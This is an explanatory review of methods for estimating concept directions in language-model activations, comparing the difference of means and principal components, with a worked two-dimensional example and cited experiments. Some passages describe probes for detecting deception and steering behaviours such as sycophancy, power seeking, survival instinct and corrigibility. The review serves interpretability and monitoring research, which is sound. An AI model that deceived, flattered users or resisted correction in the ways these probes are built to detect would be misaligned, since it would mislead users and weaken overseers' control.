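# Estimating concept directions in language models: difference of means, principal components, discriminant analysis and regression

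## What a concept direction is and how an estimate of one is judged

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that corresponds to one concept, such as the truth of a statement, positive sentiment or an intention to deceive. Researchers use such a vector to detect the concept in a text, by measuring how far the model's activations lie along it, and to change the model's behaviour, by adding it to the activations while the model runs. They have to estimate each direction from examples, and the common estimation methods give different vectors.

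### Activations and the examples that go in

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, a vector of usually several thousand numbers. Most work on concept directions takes activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the residual stream at a chosen layer as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer.

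Estimating a concept direction requires choosing which layer and token to take activations from. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose them by experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending in a true statement (Toronto is in Canada) and stored its activations. Then they ran it on the same prompt with a false statement (Chicago is in Canada), swapped in one stored activation at a time, and measured how much each swap changed the probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE". One group of activations with a large effect was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it, and for this model they used layer 15 at the full stop. When they used activations from the last word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes reflected the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

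When the evidence for a concept is spread over a passage, researchers often average activations over its tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, mark the tokens that may carry the behaviour, then use either the activation at the last marked token or the mean over all the marked tokens.

The examples are either labelled data or contrastive pairs. Labelled data is a set of texts with the concept and a set without it, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews. A contrastive pair is two inputs that differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio take a true fact, cut off its last five words so that it could still end truthfully or not, and place it after an instruction that the assistant is honest or after one that it is deceptive. They use only the activations over the fact,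 which is identical in both versions, because the instruction states the label and would make detection trivial. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a paired difference, which cancels whatever the pair shares.

Real pairs are often looser than that. For awareness of high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio use a different data set, Models Under Pressure, in which one pair matches a request for help designing a park with a request for help assessing whether a dam will fail. The two requests differ in stakes, but also in topic, wording and tone. These other differences are nuisance variation, and much of the disagreement between estimators comes from how they treat it. Whether examples are paired also limits the choice of method. According to *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), the principal-component method needs pairs, while the difference of means needs only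 the two piles.

### Why expect a direction at all

The assumption behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. It goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people mean at least three different things by it:

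- the differences between matched pairs all lie along one line (subspace);
- a linear function of the activation predicts the concept (measurement);
- adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone (intervention).

It is not obvious that a concept with one of these properties has the others.

The linear representation hypothesis can be useful without holding for every concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version (all features are directions), which has counterexamples such as days of the week arranged in a circle, from a weak version (some are), which almost nothing could refute. They argue that a claim of linearity is definite only once it specifies the model, layer, feature and data set. Their best illustration is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear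 probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence for a non-linear code. Probes that distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. The board information was linear, but the first probes had targeted the wrong concept. Steering needs only the weak version, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that even an approximate version often suffices, though directions drift across layers and languages.

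### Reading and steering need different objects

To read a concept from an activation h, we multiply h entry by entry with a probe w and add the products to get the score w·h. A high score means the concept is present. To steer the model, we choose a vector v and a strength c, replace h with h + cv, and run the remaining layers on the result.

The probe w and the steering vector v are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of a few thousand numbers. The probe is a linear function that turns an activation into a score, while the steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show the difference by examining how a change of coordinates affects each.

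In two dimensions, if the displacement and the probe are both (1, 1), the displacement's score is 2 and the cosine between the two vectors is 1. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation, and adjusting later computations to compensate, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The displacement becomes (2, 1), and the probe must become (0.5, 1) to keep the score at 2, so the cosine falls to 0.8. In general, if activations change by an invertible matrix A, displacements change by A and probes by the inverse transpose of A. Yao and colleagues prove that no non-trivial conversion from probes to displacements stays consistent under all such changes. Converting one into the other requires first choosing an inner product, which defines length and angle.

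Training does not determine which inner product to use, at least at the last layer. Park and colleagues show that one can transform the final activations and make a compensating change to the word vectors that score them without changing any predicted probability. They propose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language (English or French) and gender (male or female), are orthogonal. They prove that under this inner product, the vector for reading a concept and the vector for steering it are the same. Lee and colleagues object that the result covers only the last layer, whereas most probing and steering happens in the middle layers. Nearly everybody uses the ordinary Euclidean inner product, under which the two vectors may differ.

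*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) puts the same distinction in statistical terms, calling the probe a filter and the displacement a pattern. The pattern is the way activations move when the concept changes. The filter is the set of weights that makes the concept easiest to read from the activations. A good filter must respond to the concept but not to nuisance features, and the second requirement can tilt it well away from the pattern. A filter may also rely on anything that accompanies the concept. In an example from Park and colleagues, if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could score better by also detecting gender, and steering with that probe would then affect gender too.

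### The measures

**AUROC** measures how well a direction detects a concept. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy because it needs no threshold, and a threshold that suits one estimator's scores has no meaning for another's. AUROC also doesn't depend on the length of the probe, since doubling every score doesn't change their order.

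**Cosine similarity** is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for vectors at right angles. In high dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost always nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d in d dimensions. The model in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) has 2,304 dimensions, which gives a typical cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.1 is small but about five times what is typical for unrelated vectors. Two directions can both be good detectors even if the cosine between them is low. In that study, two directions with a cosine of only 0.11 each have an AUROC of about 1.

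**The steering effect** is the change in a chosen behaviour when the vector is added to the model's activations. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker measure the change in the margin by which the model favours the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they measure the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". The effect depends heavily on the vector's length, so a poor direction added at high strength can beat a good one added at low strength. The same nominal strength can also have different effects in different models. Sadeghi and Becker scale the vector to the size of the activation, but the strength that suited two of their models still produced a side effect about 100 times larger in the third, Gemma-3-12B.

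They address this by measuring the **side effect** of steering. They run the model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia with and without steering, and average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Zero means that steering left the predictions on neutral text unchanged. They then compare all directions at strengths that produce the same small side effect, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept. This is about the fairest comparison available, but they acknowledge that two directions that disturb neutral text equally may still disturb the task itself by different amounts.

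**The normalised indirect effect**, or NIE, comes from Marks and Tegmark and measures the share of the gap between the classes that an intervention closes. The model reads a statement and has to label it TRUE or FALSE, and the quantity of interest is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. For steering false statements towards true,

NIE = (steered false − unsteered false) / (unsteered true − unsteered false).

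Suppose the average is −0.6 on false statements and +0.8 on true ones, and steering raises the average on false statements to +0.1. Steering has closed 0.7 of a gap of 1.4, so the NIE is 0.5. An NIE of 0 means steering did not change the average, and an NIE of 1 means the model treats false statements as true with the same confidence as it does true ones. The NIE is above 1 if steering raises the average past +0.8, and below 0 if steering lowers it.

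Computing the NIE requires a rule for the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gives that statement the same probe score as the average true one. Bajwa and Poesio adopt the rule so that one unit always means one class gap, but each probe measures that gap along its own direction. A direction at an angle θ to the mean difference therefore gets a length of cos θ times the length of the mean difference. A probe that tilts far from the mean difference gets a shorter push, so part of any shortfall in its NIE may come from the length rather than the direction. Comparing directions at equal side effect avoids this problem. Bajwa and Poesio also caution that the NIE measures how the model classifies a text and may not match what the model writes when it generates freely.

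### An example in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example can show most of what goes wrong in estimating a concept direction, and it is easier to picture than one with thousands of dimensions. The example below is a numerical version of a sketch by Marks and Tegmark, in which a nuisance feature lies at an oblique angle to the concept direction.

Let activations have a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Examples without the concept centre on (−1, 0) and examples with it on (1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0), a step of length 2 to the right. Within each class two things vary. A nuisance feature (the length of the text, say) moves activations back and forth along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which points up and to the right at about 53 degrees, with variance 9. On top of that there is noise of variance 1, the same in every direction. Both are Gaussian and neither depends on the concept.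 The within-class covariance is then the identity matrix plus 9 times the outer product of (0.6, 0.8) with itself:

| | horizontal | vertical |
|---|---|---|
| **horizontal** | 4.24 | 4.32 |
| **vertical** | 4.32 | 6.76 |

Plotted, the two classes form long, thin clouds side by side, both leaning to the right. Each cloud has a standard deviation of √10, about 3.2, along its length and 1 across it. Their centres are only 2 apart, so the clouds overlap heavily. The vertical coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so it is useless for detection on its own. But it is positively correlated with the horizontal coordinate, because the nuisance feature moves both.

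For any probe w the AUROC has a closed form here. The difference in score between a random positive and a random negative example is Gaussian with mean w·Δμ and variance 2wᵀΣw, where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ the within-class covariance, so

AUROC = Φ( w·Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw) ),

with Φ the standard normal distribution function. The purely vertical probe (0, 1) gives Φ(0) = 0.5, chance, as it should.

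For paired data, the example must also specify how the nuisance feature varies within a pair. If both members have the same nuisance value, it cancels in their difference, but if their values are independent, the nuisance variance in the difference doubles to 18. By construction, switching the concept on with everything else fixed moves an activation by (2, 0). The example specifies only where activations lie, so any conclusion about steering also has to state an assumption about how later layers respond to a push in some other direction.

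### Four estimators and a puzzle

The difference of means is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The first principal component of paired differences is the axis along which those differences vary most. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as a common choice alongside the mean difference and trained probes. Linear discriminant analysis corrects the mean difference for the within-class covariance. Ridge and logistic regression fit a probe to predict the label, usually with a penalty on large weights.

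The direction that detects a concept best is often not the best one for steering. Marks and Tegmark found that probes with very similar accuracy differed widely in how much they could change the model's output, and the plain mean difference usually changed it most. Sadeghi and Becker found the best detector and the best steering direction at different places in all six of their main combinations of model and concept. Such a split is possible because filters and patterns are different objects, but this does not predict how wide the split should be in a real model, or explain why Bajwa and Poesio saw the usual order reverse for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false claim.

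## The difference of means

The difference of means is the simplest of the four estimators. Computing and using it takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of texts with the concept and a set without it. Store one activation per text, always from the same layer and token position.
2. Average the activations in each set. Call the results μ₊ and μ₋.
3. Subtract them to get the direction, v = μ₊ − μ₋.
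4. To detect the concept in a new activation h, compute the score v·h. Compare it with the threshold v·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2, the score of the point halfway between the two means.
5. To steer, replace h with h + cv.

Setting c = 1 moves the average negative example exactly onto the average positive one. A larger c moves it past that point, and a negative c moves it in the opposite direction. The method needs no gradients or training, so it takes little compute. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports making a vector for a model with 7 billion parameters in less than five minutes on one GPU. The halfway threshold makes sense if the two classes are about equally common and equally spread out. Otherwise, setting a threshold on held-out data is safer.

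### What pairing changes

If the data come as n contrastive pairs, the natural thing to do is average the paired differences. But an average of differences is a difference of averages:

(1/n) Σ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ) = (1/n) Σ h₊ᵢ − (1/n) Σ h₋ᵢ = μ₊ − μ₋.

So shuffling which negative is paired with which positive does not change the vector.

Pairing matters earlier, during data collection. Suppose activations in each class have variance σ² along a given direction in activation space, and the two members of a pair have correlation ρ along it. With n pairs, the variance of the estimated mean difference along that direction is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. Unrelated texts have ρ = 0. Good pairs share topic, length and wording, which makes ρ high and the error small.

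In the two-dimensional example, the variance along the nuisance direction (0.6, 0.8) is 10, of which the nuisance feature accounts for 9. With 50 positive and 50 unrelated negative texts, the standard error along this direction is 0.63, which tilts the estimate by about 12 degrees. With 50 pairs whose members share the nuisance value, ρ is 0.9, so the standard error falls to 0.2 and the tilt to about 4 degrees. Here, pairing reduces the error as much as collecting ten times as many unpaired texts would.

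The identity holds only when both averages give every example the same weight. Suppose one question has one true answer and three false ones, and another has three true answers and one false one. Most of the true answers then come from the second question and most of the false ones from the first, so the difference of the pooled means includes the difference in subject between the two questions. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) avoids this by computing a vector for each question and averaging these vectors with equal weight.

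### One vector, several names

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced Activation Addition, the immediate predecessor of the averaged difference. This method takes the difference between the activations of two prompts, for example one expressing love and one expressing hate. With only one pair, any other difference between the prompts also ends up in the vector. Panickssery and colleagues report that Activation Addition did not work consistently across behaviours, and they use hundreds of pairs to average out the noise.

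Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, call the averaged version the mass mean shift. They study truthfulness, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They apply the shift to the outputs of individual attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between token positions. To choose the heads, they train a probe on each head's output at the last token and rank the heads by the probe's accuracy. In the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, they shift the output in the direction from the false mean to the true mean for every token the model generates.

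They also measure strength differently. They push by α standard deviations of the activations along the direction, and they settled on α = 15 as their main setting. In the two-dimensional example, the pooled standard deviation along the horizontal axis is about 2.3 and the gap between the class means is 2, so a strength of 15 would be about 17 class gaps under this convention and exactly 15 in the recipe above. Comparing strengths across papers requires checking the units.

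Panickssery and colleagues call the method Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA, and apply it to the residual stream. Each pair is one multiple-choice question, followed either by the answer letter that shows the behaviour or by the other letter, so the two inputs differ by a single token. They take the activation at that token. When steering, they add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. To pick a layer, they steered at each one with multipliers c = 1 and c = −1 and kept the one with the largest effect, layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept c small because larger multipliers made the model's open-ended answers worse.

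Marks and Tegmark use the name "mass-mean probing" for two different detection probes. The plain one subtracts the overall mean from every activation x and computes σ(v·x), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they instead use linear discriminant analysis, computing σ(vᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the within-class covariance. The accuracy they report on data from the training distribution is therefore for the discriminant direction, and only the accuracy on other data sets is for the plain mean difference.

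### The spread plays no part

Only the two means enter the formula. How widely activations scatter around the means, and in which directions, has no influence on v.

This can be a strength for steering. In the two-dimensional example, v is (2, 0), or (1, 0) at unit length, so the estimator recovers the concept's displacement exactly, even though the clouds are slanted and overlap heavily. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that if the concept moves every activation by one constant vector, the mean of the paired differences is that vector. They also prove that even when the differences vary between pairs, no other fixed displacement has a lower mean squared error over the pairs.

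As a detector the same vector is mediocre:

AUROC = Φ( 2 / √(2 × 4.24) ) = Φ(0.687) ≈ 0.75.

With the halfway threshold, v classifies 69% of examples correctly. Accuracy is low mainly because the nuisance feature contributes 3.24 of the 4.24 units of variance in the horizontal coordinate. A probe could use the vertical coordinate to estimate the nuisance value and subtract it, but the mean difference gives that coordinate a weight of zero because the classes have the same average there. If the nuisance variance rose from 9 to 900, v would still be (2, 0), but its AUROC would fall to 0.53.

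### Confounds

A nuisance feature with the same average in both classes cancels, given enough data. If its average differs between the classes, v includes that difference along with the concept, and the formula cannot separate the two.

Suppose the nuisance feature in the example is text length, and that whoever collected the data happened to pick longer texts for the positive class. Let the feature's average be 1.5 higher there, which is half its standard deviation. The mean difference becomes

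(2, 0) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 1.2),

which is 22 degrees away from the concept. A million examples would give the same answer to more decimal places. Steering with this vector pushes the model towards longer text as well as towards the concept. Testing the vector as a detector on the same data would not raise the alarm either, since its AUROC there is 0.79, better than the 0.75 of the clean direction on clean data. On data where length and concept are unrelated it drops to 0.68.

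In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced a confound of this sort into real data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topics. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and another of equal size drew about 90% of its examples from one topic. Their direction was a class mean minus the average of all the class means, which is a slightly shortened version of the mean difference between that class and the average of the others. With the skewed data, its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so it mostly represented the topic. Its steering score, which combines concept, fluency and relevance on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they used the topic labels to subtract the topic component, the score recovered to 0.583. This is good evidence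 that the topic component caused the drop, but the correction requires topic labels, which someone unaware of the confound wouldn't have.

Pairing removes a confound only if both members of a pair share it. In CAA, the members always end in different letters, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at that position always separate by letter, whatever the behaviour. If "A" is the answer showing the behaviour in 70% of the questions, the averaged vector includes 40% of the A-minus-B letter difference (70% minus 30%). An even split cancels this difference, so it is important to balance the letters across the data set.

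Other confounds naturally occur with the concept. For example, true statements are usually more probable text. On simple statements about which country a city is in, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns. A truth direction computed from those statements alone could therefore be partly a direction for plausible text. In the negated versions the correlation is −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" even after "The city of Paris is not in". Since the two correlations have opposite signs, training on both sets partly cancels the contribution of text probability.

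### Subtracting a global mean

Some concepts have no natural opposite to supply a negative class. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes a baseline that steers a model towards a task, such as giving antonyms, by averaging the activations on prompts that demonstrate the task and adding that average to the model's activations. But the average also contains whatever those activations share with activations on any other text. Subtracting a general mean removes most of this shared part and improves the steering.

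Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, use this idea for image classifiers. They take the mean activation over images of a concept and subtract the global mean, meaning the mean over those images and a set of random ones together. They show that with equal class sizes the expected result is half the mean difference. The direction is in fact the same for any class sizes. If a share π of the sample is positive, the global mean is πμ₊ + (1 − π)μ₋, and so

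μ₊ − μ_global = (1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋).

The threshold does change, because FastCAV puts it at the global mean. In the two-dimensional example with 10% positives, the global mean is at (−0.8, 0), close to the center of the negative class. The probe then misclassifies 46% of the negatives as positive, compared with 31% using the halfway threshold.

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering image models, lists FastCAV, the difference of means and a "pattern-based" vector as separate methods. The pattern-based vector is the covariance between activation and label divided by the variance of the label. With labels of 0 and 1, the covariance is π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋) and the variance is π(1 − π), so the quotient is the difference of means. All three methods give the same vector when scaled to unit length, so agreement between them is not independent evidence.

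If the global mean instead comes from a separate collection of ordinary text, the vector is the difference between the mean of the concept examples and the mean of that collection. Any average difference in format, length or subject between the two sets of text is then a confound.

### Robust averages and bad examples

A single extreme activation can shift a mean a long way. The values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have a mean of 1.0, but if the last is recorded as 51, the mean rises to about 11 while the median stays at 1.0. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore include a difference of medians, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. Its drawback is that the result depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the activation space, taking the medians and rotating back can give a different direction.

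The geometric median does not have this problem. It is the point y that minimises the sum of distances Σ‖y − hᵢ‖ to the activations, and the concept direction is the difference between the two classes' medians. The geometric median has no closed formula, but Weiszfeld's algorithm finds it by repeatedly averaging the activations, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) notes that it coincides with the mean when the distribution is symmetric, so on clean, symmetric data the difference of medians and the difference of means estimate the same direction.

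The benefit of replacing the mean with the geometric median depends on the model. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the two over all activations in 19 models and found close agreement in 15. In the other four, a few tokens with extreme activations made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In a difference between class means, outliers that occur equally in both classes would largely cancel.

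Bad training data are probably a more common worry than extreme tokens. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted varying shares of 800 training pairs for behaviours such as power seeking and survival instinct. Steering with the mean difference mostly still worked until the corrupted share passed 10–20%. Much of this follows from the algebra, since swapping the labels in a share ε of the pairs turns the expected vector into (1 − 2ε)v. Swapping 20% of the labels therefore keeps the vector's direction but cuts its length to 60%. Anderson and colleagues also found that the vector became much shorter while its angle changed little, and they point out that retuning the steering strength would undo nearly all the harm.

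Replacing pairs with examples of another behaviour is worse, because the vector becomes (1 − ε)v + εv′, where v′ is the other behaviour's direction. This is another confound, and it can add the other behaviour to the model's output. Most of the robust means Anderson and colleagues tried did not help, but an estimator by Lee and Valiant did. It finds the central part of the data and gives points less weight the further they lie outside it. It nearly matched the results from clean data in most conditions, but was less reliable when the injected behaviour had a direction similar to the intended one. They suspect that in those cases it fails to separate the overlapping examples and discards some of the genuine ones.

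## The first principal component of paired differences

A researcher can get a single vector from paired differences by averaging them or by finding the axis along which they are longest. Principal component analysis (PCA) can find this axis, but standard PCA software first subtracts the average difference, which is usually what the researcher is looking for.

PCA finds perpendicular axes for a set of points, starting with the one along which the points vary most. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of methods for learning features from data, describes these axes as the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning. For a covariance matrix, the amount of stretch (the eigenvalue) is the variance in that direction. The first principal component is therefore the unit vector w that maximizes wᵀCw. Since the variance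 along −w is the same, PCA doesn't determine which direction along the axis corresponds to more of the concept.

Learning an axis from several pairs predates language-model steering. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used pairs of words whose definitions differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", to find a gender subspace in a 300-dimensional word embedding. They wanted to remove stereotypes from the embedding. When they projected occupations onto the she–he direction alone, "homemaker" and "nurse" were at one end and "maestro" and "skipper" at the other.

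### The reading-vector recipe

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, brought the method to language models. They call it Linear Artificial Tomography, or LAT, by analogy with brain scans, and it has five steps:

1. Put each text into a template that asks about the concept. For happiness, the template tells the model to consider the happiness in a scenario and ends with "The happiness of the scenario is". Store the activation at the last token.
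2. Group the texts into pairs, usually between 5 and 128 of them, and subtract one activation from the other.
3. Normalise each difference. In the version that Zaigrajew and colleagues test, this means dividing it by its length.
4. Take the first principal component of the normalised differences. This is the "reading vector".
5. Use labelled examples to choose the sign, so that positive examples score higher.

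The pairs can be random and unlabelled when the target is a concept such as happiness. For a behaviour such as honesty, each pair contains the same text twice, once after each of two opposite instructions, and Zou and colleagues multiply every other difference by −1.

Step 3 gives every pair the same weight, so a few very long differences cannot determine the axis on their own. But a pair that hardly differs in the concept, and whose difference may be mostly noise, then counts as much as a pair that differs a lot.

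### What the component consists of

Write a paired difference as d = Δμ + e, where Δμ is the mean difference and e is whatever this pair has on top of it. Averaged over pairs, e is zero, so the cross terms vanish in the average outer product of d with itself:

E[ddᵀ] = ΔμΔμᵀ + C,

where C is now the covariance of the differences. The left-hand side is the uncentred second moment. For a unit vector w, the average squared length of the differences along w is

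wᵀE[ddᵀ]w = (w·Δμ)² + wᵀCw.

PCA without centring picks the w that maximises this sum. The first term is large when w is close to the direction of the mean difference, and the second is large when the paired differences vary a lot along w, whatever the reason.

The two estimators agree only if multiplying the second moment by Δμ gives a multiple of Δμ. The product is ‖Δμ‖²Δμ + CΔμ, so CΔμ must also be a multiple of Δμ. This means that the mean difference must be an axis of the leftover variation, which is always true if that variation is isotropic (equal in all directions). When Δμ is an axis, it is the top component only if ‖Δμ‖² plus the leftover variance along Δμ exceeds the largest leftover variance at right angles to it. When Δμ is not an axis, the top component tilts away from it, and the tilt is small only if ‖Δμ‖² is much larger than the leftover variance.

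In the two-dimensional example, Δμ is (2, 0), so the concept adds 4 to the horizontal entry of the second moment. If the pairs are unmatched, so that their members have independent nuisance values, C is twice the within-class covariance and the second moment is

| | horizontal | vertical |
|---|---|---|
| **horizontal** | 12.48 | 8.64 |
| **vertical** | 8.64 | 13.52 |

The first principal component of the paired differences points at about 47 degrees. The nuisance feature is at 53 degrees and the concept is at 0, so this estimate of the concept direction mostly reflects the nuisance feature. Given enough data, the mean difference of the same pairs points exactly along the concept. The gap between the classes would have to grow from 2 to about 7.2 to bring the first principal component within 10 degrees of the concept.

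A nuisance feature at right angles to the concept can make the estimate worse than an oblique one would. If the nuisance feature in the example were vertical, the second-moment matrix would have diagonal entries of 6 (horizontal) and 20 (vertical), and its off-diagonal entries would be zero. The top component would then be vertical, with an AUROC of 0.5.

If the members of each pair share the nuisance value, it cancels in the difference, and the differences vary only through noise, with variance 2 in every direction. The second moment is then 6 horizontally and 2 vertically, so the top component is exactly the concept axis. Pairing therefore changes the direction PCA finds even with unlimited data, whereas the previous section showed that it only makes the mean difference more precise.

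### Centring, and how flipping the pairs undoes it

Ordinary PCA subtracts the mean from the data before it does anything else. Applied to paired differences, this removes Δμ and leaves C alone, so the concept's average effect plays no further part. The example gives the following directions, as angles from the concept axis:

| Pairs | Not centred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent nuisance values | 47° (AUROC 0.62) | 53° (AUROC 0.61) |
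| Shared nuisance value | 0° (AUROC 0.75) | no preferred direction |

In the bottom right cell, the leftover variance is 2 in every direction, so the first component depends entirely on chance variation in the sample. The normalisation in step 3, which these figures leave out, makes this case worse. The normalised differences lie on a circle, mostly on its right-hand side, where the circle is nearly vertical. After centring, their variance is about 0.32 vertically and 0.18 horizontally, so the first component is perpendicular to the concept.

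In *Two bugs in repeng*, the blogger bamdad describes how centring affects the directions found by repeng, a library for making steering vectors. Bamdad used one fixed positive prompt ("Tell me about oceans.") and a list of different negative prompts. If the positive activation is always p, the differences p − nᵢ vary only because the negatives nᵢ vary. Centring removes the average difference, including everything the oceans prompt contributed, so the first component of the centred differences is the first component of the negatives. The absolute cosine between these two components was 1.000 at every layer, as expected from the algebra. When bamdad split the data in half and compared the directions from the halves, the cosine was about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for the mean difference. The post covers only this fixed-positive design, but centring also subtracts the mean difference when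 the positives vary.

The same post reports that repeng by default used a randomised PCA algorithm without a fixed seed. For weak or abstract concepts, repeated runs on the same data gave vectors with pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.52 to 0.90.

Flipping the order of the pairs at random solves the centring problem. It turns about half the differences from d into −d, so their average is close to zero and centring has almost nothing to subtract. The outer products do not change, because (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ. PCA then returns the top component of the uncentred second moment. The alternating sign in Zou and colleagues' recipe for behaviours has the same effect. (Subtracting a common mean from all the raw activations beforehand does no harm here, since it cancels in every difference.)

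EasySteer, a software library for steering (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), offers two versions of the method. "Diff PCA" applies PCA directly to the differences. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members and applies PCA to the resulting vectors. For a pair with difference d, these are d/2 and −d/2, so the full set has mean zero and its covariance is a quarter of the uncentred second moment of the differences. Center PCA therefore keeps the mean difference, despite its name, while Diff PCA loses it if the PCA routine centres its input. On the example's matched pairs, Center PCA gives the concept axis, and Diff PCA with ordinary centring gives an arbitrary direction.

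EasySteer chooses the sign by comparing the average projections of the positive and negative examples and reversing the vector if the negatives score higher. This checks the sign of w·Δμ. It works well if the component is roughly parallel to the mean difference. If the two are nearly at right angles, w·Δμ is close to zero and its sign depends on noise, so steering "towards" the concept may push away from it.

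### The case for the mean, and the evidence

Im and Li also argue against PCA using their constant-shift case, in which every paired difference is the same vector v*. The mean difference recovers v* exactly, but the differences have no variance, so their first principal component is undefined.

That argument holds for PCA with centring. Without centring, the second moment is v*v*ᵀ, and its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along v*. Alternating the signs of the differences would also recover the axis, though not the length of the shift. The example is a good reason to avoid centring paired differences, but it does not show that the recipe for behaviours fails.

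Their more general result, that the mean difference has the lowest squared error of any fixed displacement, separates it from uncentred PCA. The average squared distance between a paired difference d and a fixed vector v is ‖Δμ − v‖² plus the total variance of the differences, so v = Δμ minimises it. Uncentred PCA instead finds the line through the origin that lies closest to the differences, which allows each pair its own multiple of the direction, including a negative one. Steering usually adds the same vector to every activation, so finding the best fixed displacement is closer to what the researcher wants. But a displacement with a small squared error in activation space need not have a large effect on behaviour.

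Im and Li then test the methods on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. They steer seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth seeking, at layer 13. On multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the answer letter that matches the behaviour, across all seven behaviours, is 71% with the mean difference, 56% with a trained classifier and 53% with PCA of the differences. PCA of the pooled activations, which ignores the pairing, also gets 53%. The mean difference does best on all seven behaviours, both when steering toward the behaviour and when steering away from it.

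Some of this gap may come from the lengths of the vectors. Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to length 1 and chose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3, so these vectors can move an activation by at most 3 units however far apart the classes are, while the mean difference keeps its natural length. But the PCA directions were also poor. When Im and Li plotted the activations for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the positive and negative examples separated along the mean difference but not along the PCA direction, which was almost at right angles to the axis on which the classes differed.

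The answer letters are a likely reason. Im and Li build on the set-up of Panickssery and colleagues, in which the two members of a pair always end in different letters. If each letter marks the behaviour in half of the pairs, the letter difference cancels in the mean but not in PCA, because the outer product removes its sign. Suppose the behaviour moves activations by 2 units and the letter moves them by 3 units at right angles to that. The mean difference then contains only the behaviour. The second moment is 4 along the behaviour direction and 9 along the letter direction, so the top component is the letter direction, with or without centring. For PCA, balancing a confound across pairs is not enough, because both members of each pair need to share it.

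The mean difference also had weaknesses in these experiments. On questions for which the model already preferred the matching answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points. Im and Li point out that they built the vector to move negative examples to the positive side, and it can do harm when an example is already there. On open-ended questions, they measured how much higher GPT-4 rated the behaviour when the model was steered towards it than when it was steered away. The mean difference had the largest effect for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three.

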